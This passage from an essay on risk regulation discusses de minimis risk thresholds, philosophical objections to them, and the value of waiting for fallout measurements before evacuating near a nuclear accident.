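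The Food and Drug Administration's one-in-a-million figure was for a lifetime, while Britain's broadly acceptable risk is one in a million each year, or about 70 in a million over 70 years. The NRC's proposed rules would let licensees skip the analysis of public doses below 0.25 mSv a year. At a risk of 5% per sievert, a dose of 0.25 mSv every year for 70 years carries a risk of about 875 in a million.

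#### How grouping changes the answer

The result also depends on what counts as one risk. Suppose a factory releases 100 chemicals, each of which gives people living nearby a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2 million. Each chemical falls below a threshold of 1 in a million, but together they carry a risk of 50 in a million. A company could get under the threshold by splitting one process into several and reporting them separately.

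The number of people exposed also matters. A risk of 1 in 2 million to each of 300 million people causes 150 expected deaths a year, and a threshold based on individual risk leaves out all of them. The NRC's 50-mile cut-off had a similar effect on the analysis of spent fuel pools.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a threshold for ignoring small risks will either tell people to ignore risks they should not ignore, even a person's certain death, or be impossible for ordinary people with limited information to use. Suppose someone is sure to die today in one of 10 million equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so anyone who applies a threshold above that to each way separately will ignore a certain death. Adding up all the ways before applying the threshold avoids this, but it requires people to identify and estimate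 every tiny risk, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

The risk analysts Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). The philosopher Martin Smith has since proposed a threshold based on how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is very improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that their objection also works against this version. Smith replies to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggests ways to modify his proposal.

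Abnormality could be a dangerous standard for regulators. Smith treats a fatal crash on an ordinary drive as a risk he can ignore, which is reasonable for one driver on one trip. A transport ministry can't do the same, because fatal crashes happen somewhere in the country every day. A tsunami that overwhelms a nuclear power station's defences would also have seemed abnormal to nearly everyone before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011.

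Stefánsson and Lundgren are right that a threshold below which risks are ignored can't be a basic principle of rational choice, but it can still be a sensible way to save effort. The test should be whether studying the risk is worth the cost. A yearly risk of one in a million to 1,000 people causes 0.001 expected deaths a year, worth about $10,000 at $10 million per death, so a $2 million study would be a waste of money. The same risk to 10 million people causes ten expected deaths a year, worth $100 million, and is well worth studying. Regulators should add together all the risks that a single decision could change, so a factory's 100 chemicals should count as one risk if one filter would remove them all.

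A threshold is also useful only if the risk estimate is trustworthy. Under the correction for model error that Ord and colleagues proposed, a calculated risk of one in a billion is a poor reason to stop investigating a hazard if there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong.

### Waiting for better information

Officials can sometimes wait to decide until they know more. Waiting has value if the information will arrive in time, if it could change the decision, and if the delay doesn't rule out the better option.

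Information about the harm from low doses mostly fails these tests. If the three columns in the district's table are equally likely, the expected number of deaths with sheltering is 7.3. Officials who knew which column was right could choose the best action for it, which would reduce the expected number to 6. That knowledge would therefore prevent only 1.3 expected deaths, and ICRP doubts that research will ever provide it.

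Measurements of fallout are much more useful. Suppose officials don't yet know whether the district's first-year dose will be 4 mSv or 60 mSv, and consider the two equally likely. If harm is proportional to dose, staying would cause two deaths in the first case and 30 in the second, an average of 16. Evacuating at once would cause 12 deaths, so it is the better immediate choice.

Now suppose survey teams can measure the fallout within two weeks, during which residents will receive a tenth of the year's dose. If the dose proves low, everyone stays and two people die. If it proves high, everyone leaves, and three people die from the dose already received and 12 from the move. The average is 8.5 deaths, which is 3.5 fewer than evacuating at once. Waiting is still better as long as residents receive less than a third of the year's dose before the results arrive. If officials also use the two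 weeks to find ambulances and hospital beds, and so halve the deaths from the move, the average falls to 5.5.

Waiting to evacuate has an advantage because people who stay can still leave later, while the death of a patient during evacuation is irreversible. This no longer holds if a large radioactive release may be hours away, as officials feared in March 2011, because residents who wait could receive a dangerous dose before they can escape.

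Waiting would also reveal little about the risk of fires in spent fuel pools. Fires are so rare that another decade without one would hardly change anyone's estimate, and the fuel would stay in the pools in the meantime. New studies of earthquakes or of operators' behaviour could be more informative, but the NRC would have to commission them.

Governments can still act on later information if they keep their decisions reversible, as Japan did by leaving many of its closed reactors intact. Germany did not do this. Keeping an idle reactor ready to run costs money every year, so a government should pay for it only while new information might still change its decision.
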